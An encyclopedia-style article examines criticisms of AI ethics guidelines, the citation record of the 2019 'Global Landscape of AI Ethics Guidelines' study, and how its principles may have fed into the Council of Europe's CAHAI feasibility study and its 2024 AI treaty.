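Even complete agreement among guidelines would matter little if companies and governments ignored them. Brent Mittelstadt made this objection in "Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI", published two months after the 2019 study in the same journal. Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, but he argued that medicine has advantages that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of helping patients and have formal duties towards them. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and professional bodies that can punish misconduct. An AI developer may have none of these, and may have stronger duties to an employer than to the people the system affects.

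Luke Munn went further in "The uselessness of AI ethics" (2022). He called AI principles meaningless, because people can interpret them in incompatible ways; isolated, because the industry and technical education largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. The disagreements that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found support the first complaint. Hagendorff had already made the third, writing that AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims" (quoted in *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace*, a paper on an Australian health and safety scorecard). In *Politics by Automatic Means?* (2022), Cole, Cant and colleagues added that most guidelines interpret AI ethics narrowly and that high-level principles are hard to apply in workplaces.

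The contents of the guidelines partly support the critics. Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed, 98% were soft law and only 2% included practical tools, such as self-assessment questionnaires or methods for reducing bias in a model. Even among government documents, fewer than a fifth proposed binding rules. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the survey, reported that only 9% of Hagendorff's sample explained how to implement the principles technically.

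But these figures describe documents, and Mittelstadt and Munn mostly give reasons to expect guidelines to fail. To find out whether guidelines do fail, researchers would have to compare what organisations did before and after adopting them, or compare similar organisations with and without them. A company might ignore a detailed toolkit but change its behaviour because of a one-page list that managers must follow.

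Schomäcker and colleagues replied in 2026 that such criticism does not discredit AI ethics as a whole. This seems right, because voluntary guidelines are only one product of the field. Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine supports adding professional duties and penalties to principles, but somebody would still have to decide what those duties should be. A legislator who wants to ban unfair hiring software, for example, must first say what makes it unfair, and a guideline that merely endorses "fairness" is little help.

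## How much is the study cited, and has it shaped policy?

"The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines" has roughly 2,000 citations or more, depending on the source. Scinapse, an academic search engine, showed 1,967 in December 2025. In June 2026 Rankless, a citation statistics website, had two records of the article, one with 2,359 citations and the other with 261. The smaller record may be for the preprint or a copy in a university repository. The two records total 2,620 citations, but any work listed under both would be counted twice.

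Citation counts differ between databases partly because each database can count citations only from the works it covers. Google Scholar includes theses, reports and preprints as well as journals, so its totals tend to be higher than those of Crossref, which depends on the reference lists that publishers supply. Databases also contain errors. Scinapse's record of the study, for example, leaves out Ienca.

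The rules for counting differ too. Another page on Rankless, which uses the open database OpenAlex, counts a citation only if it comes from a paper that has itself been cited. Ten of Jobin's papers had about 1,600 such citations between them. The rule excludes citations from papers that nobody has noticed, but also from recent ones that nobody has had time to cite. The difference between 1,967 in December and 2,359 in June does not show how fast the article is gaining citations, because the two counts come from different sites.

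The article is Jobin's best-known work; the next most cited of the 17 publications Rankless lists for her has 98 citations. But every citation counts the same in a total, whether a researcher built a project on the 11 principles or mentioned the article once in an introduction.

### What people cite it for

Some authors cite the study for its overall picture of the field. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, puts it first among five overviews of AI ethics principles. The report's summary of the study gives the number of documents, the four conditions for including them, and all 11 principles with the percentage of documents that mention each. It also lists, without examples, three of the study's four kinds of disagreement. It omits disagreement about which issues and people a principle concerns.

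News coverage in 2019 was less balanced, at least in the headlines. RealKM's headline, "Global convergence emerges around five ethical principles for AI", and Naratek's, "The world is divided over ethical artificial intelligence", each gave only half of the study's main finding.

Ryan and Stahl drew heavily on the study's corpus, and in 2020 Ienca and Vayena used its 11 principles to categorize a new set of documents. Reusing the categories makes results easier to compare but also more likely to agree, because researchers who sort new texts into the same 11 groups will tend to find the same 11 principles.

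These examples do not suggest that citing authors generally omit the disagreements, but they are too few to show what some 2,000 of them do. The risk of omission is probably greatest where an author needs only half a sentence on what AI guidelines have in common.

### What would count as influence on policy?

An official body can cite the study only in passing, as when a ministry mentions the 84 documents in a footnote to show that the subject is popular. It can also build its own text around the study's categories or evidence, or make a different decision because of the study. This last kind of influence is the hardest to prove, because proving it requires some idea of what would have happened without the study.

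The best-documented case concerns the Council of Europe, which is responsible for the European Convention on Human Rights. On 11 September 2019, its Committee of Ministers asked an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The study had appeared in the journal only nine days earlier, so it is unlikely to have prompted this.

CAHAI needed the kind of overview that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena had produced. According to a Council of Europe document on its work, CAHAI asked at its first full meeting for a mapping of ethical frameworks for AI and another of existing legal instruments. Ienca and Vayena wrote the mapping of ethical frameworks as independent consultants and delivered it in June 2020.

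### The 2020 report

Ienca and Vayena searched in February 2020 and found 116 documents. Government agencies had issued 39 of them, companies and their alliances 36, academic and research bodies 28, and non-governmental organisations 13. They searched in Spanish and Dutch as well as the five languages of the 2019 study, and checked the websites of 45 leading AI companies. They excluded documents from intergovernmental and supranational organisations, which the 2019 study had included. The issuers now included organisations based in China, Russia and Mexico, but still none in Africa or South America.

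The same five principles ranked highest, in almost the same proportions. This only weakly confirms the 2019 study's result, because the authors used its categories and it was one of the four lists they searched.

The report's main addition was a comparison with human rights. Sixty-two of the 116 documents recommended promoting human rights or warned against violating them. Ienca and Vayena calculated that 57.9% of documents from the Council of Europe's member states did so, compared with 49.6% of the rest, and concluded that organisations in member states address human rights more often.

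The difference amounts to only four or five documents, and the second figure combines two groups with very different shares. By the report's numbers, 14 of the 37.5 documents from observer states, mainly the United States and Japan, mention human rights. That is 37%, lower than in the member states. (The total includes a half because the authors split some documents between countries.) Among the remaining 25 documents the share is 68%, higher than in the member states. About half of those 25 seem to come from international organisations or to have no assigned country, which may explain the high figure.

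Ienca and Vayena also compared regions by principle, using software that searched documents for terms linked to each one. A single match was enough for a document to count towards a principle, so a British document that mentioned a hospital trust could in theory have counted towards trust. The comparison suggested that documents from member states emphasise solidarity and trust more than those from elsewhere, and dignity and beneficence less. Because the method was so simple, these differences are best treated as tentative.

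The report recommended that governments prioritise the five leading principles for oversight and possible binding rules. Its authors expected better compliance with principles that public and private bodies already accept. That seems optimistic, since a company may endorse transparency because the word commits it to so little, and may object once a law specifies what it must disclose. The report did warn that binding rules would probably meet public disagreement, and called for open democratic deliberation about them. It also called for more attention to human rights and for support for organisations in Africa and South America that want to write guidelines.

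### How the committee used it

The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), written by CAHAI, summarises the report's mapping over several paragraphs and agrees with its general findings. It covers the guidelines' disagreements as well as their convergence, and notes that they leave unclear whether transparency means publishing source code, opening up training data or something else. It also repeats the regional comparison but doesn't mention that this came from a keyword search.

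According to a footnote, the principles in the chapter on a possible legal framework derive from those that Ienca and Vayena identified and from the committee's own discussions. Ienca and Vayena had taken their categories from the 2019 study, so those categories can be traced into a proposal for international law.

| Principle | 2019 study (84 documents) | 2020 report (116 documents) | Place in the feasibility study |
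|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 87% | separate principle |
| Justice and fairness | 81% | 84% | separate principle |
| Non-maleficence | 71% | 72% | separate principle ("prevention of harm") |
| Responsibility | 71% | 68% | separate principle |
| Privacy | 56% | 64% | separate principle |
| Beneficence | 49% | 50% | no separate principle |
| Freedom and autonomy | 40% | 41% | separate principle |
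| Trust | 33% | 35% | no separate principle |
| Sustainability | 17% | 17% | part of "prevention of harm" |
| Dignity | 15% | 17% | separate principle |
| Solidarity | 7% | 9% | no separate principle |

The committee included dignity, which few guidelines mention, and left out beneficence, which half of them mention. Human rights law explains these choices better than the principles' popularity does, since the feasibility study describes dignity as the foundation of all human rights.

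CAHAI then turned the principles into possible rights and duties, which the 2019 study had not done. Under transparency, for example, it proposed that people should have a right to know when an AI system has made or informed a decision that significantly affects them, and to receive a meaningful explanation of how the system works. It also proposed that states require developers to document their data and algorithms so that auditors could examine them later. The committee accepted that companies have legitimate business secrets but wanted to balance these against other interests.

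### Did it change a decision?

The report supplied CAHAI with categories and evidence, but there is little sign that it changed the committee's decisions. The feasibility study's case for binding rules rests mainly on gaps in existing law, and on this point it cites other consultants, Catelijne Muller on AI's effects on human rights and Alessandro Mantelero on binding international instruments. The study also echoes Ienca and Vayena's warning about self-regulation, and adds that ethics guidelines depend entirely on the goodwill of those who follow them.

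The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, had already called for a binding instrument on AI, possibly a convention open to countries outside Europe. The finding that just over half of the guidelines mention human rights may have given CAHAI a useful argument. But the committee would have focused on human rights anyway, because its mandate required it to work from the Council of Europe's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

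The committee would probably have arrived at similar principles too. A 2018 amendment to the Council of Europe's data protection convention had added transparency and accountability to its existing protection of privacy. That December, another Council of Europe body published an ethical charter on AI in the courts, whose principles included non-discrimination, security and transparency. The charter was one of the 84 documents in the 2019 study, so some of what CAHAI received from its consultants had originated at the Council of Europe.

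The article's influence is also difficult to separate from that of its authors. The European Law Blog lists CAHAI among the bodies that Ienca served as an appointed member or expert adviser. GESDA, a Geneva foundation concerned with science and diplomacy, says in its profile *Marcello Ienca* that he has also written reports for the OECD and the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology. Policymakers evidently wanted his advice, but that does not mean they used this study.

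### From the feasibility study to the treaty

CAHAI adopted the feasibility study at its meeting of 15–17 December 2020, according to *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI*, a Council of Europe news item. A year later it adopted a final paper on the possible elements of a legal framework. The Committee of Ministers then asked a successor committee to draft a treaty, which the ministers adopted on 17 May 2024 as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law.

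The connection with the 2019 study becomes weaker at each step. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the European Union, 11 non-member states and 68 representatives of civil society and industry joined the negotiations. The explanatory report also lists the texts that the negotiators took into account, including the OECD's principles, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and the EU's AI Act. Ienca and Vayena's report is not listed, but this is only weak evidence against its influence, because the list covers legal and policy instruments, and a consultants' report is neither.

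The treaty has articles on dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, and privacy. These closely resemble the principles in the feasibility study and may have come from there, and ultimately from the 2019 study, but the resemblance alone does not establish this.

Policy principles can resemble the study's findings without having been influenced by it. The OECD's principles also call for transparency, fairness, security and accountability, but the OECD adopted them on 22 May 2019, more than three months before the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, so the study cannot have influenced them. The OECD's experts and the issuers of the 84 documents were more likely reading the same earlier texts and responding to the same worries. Later drafters could draw on the OECD's principles directly, without knowing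 about the study.

It is less clear whether the article influenced UNESCO's recommendation, which came later, in November 2021. UNESCO had already produced a preliminary study on whether to set an international standard for AI ethics by March 2019, so the project did not begin with the article. To show that the article shaped the recommendation's contents, one would need a citation, a record of the drafting or shared wording more distinctive than the word "transparency".

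The treaty's definition of an AI system comes from the OECD's revised definition of November 2023. This influence is easy to trace because the Council of Europe acknowledges it, explaining that the drafters valued the OECD's expertise and wanted countries to use the same terms.
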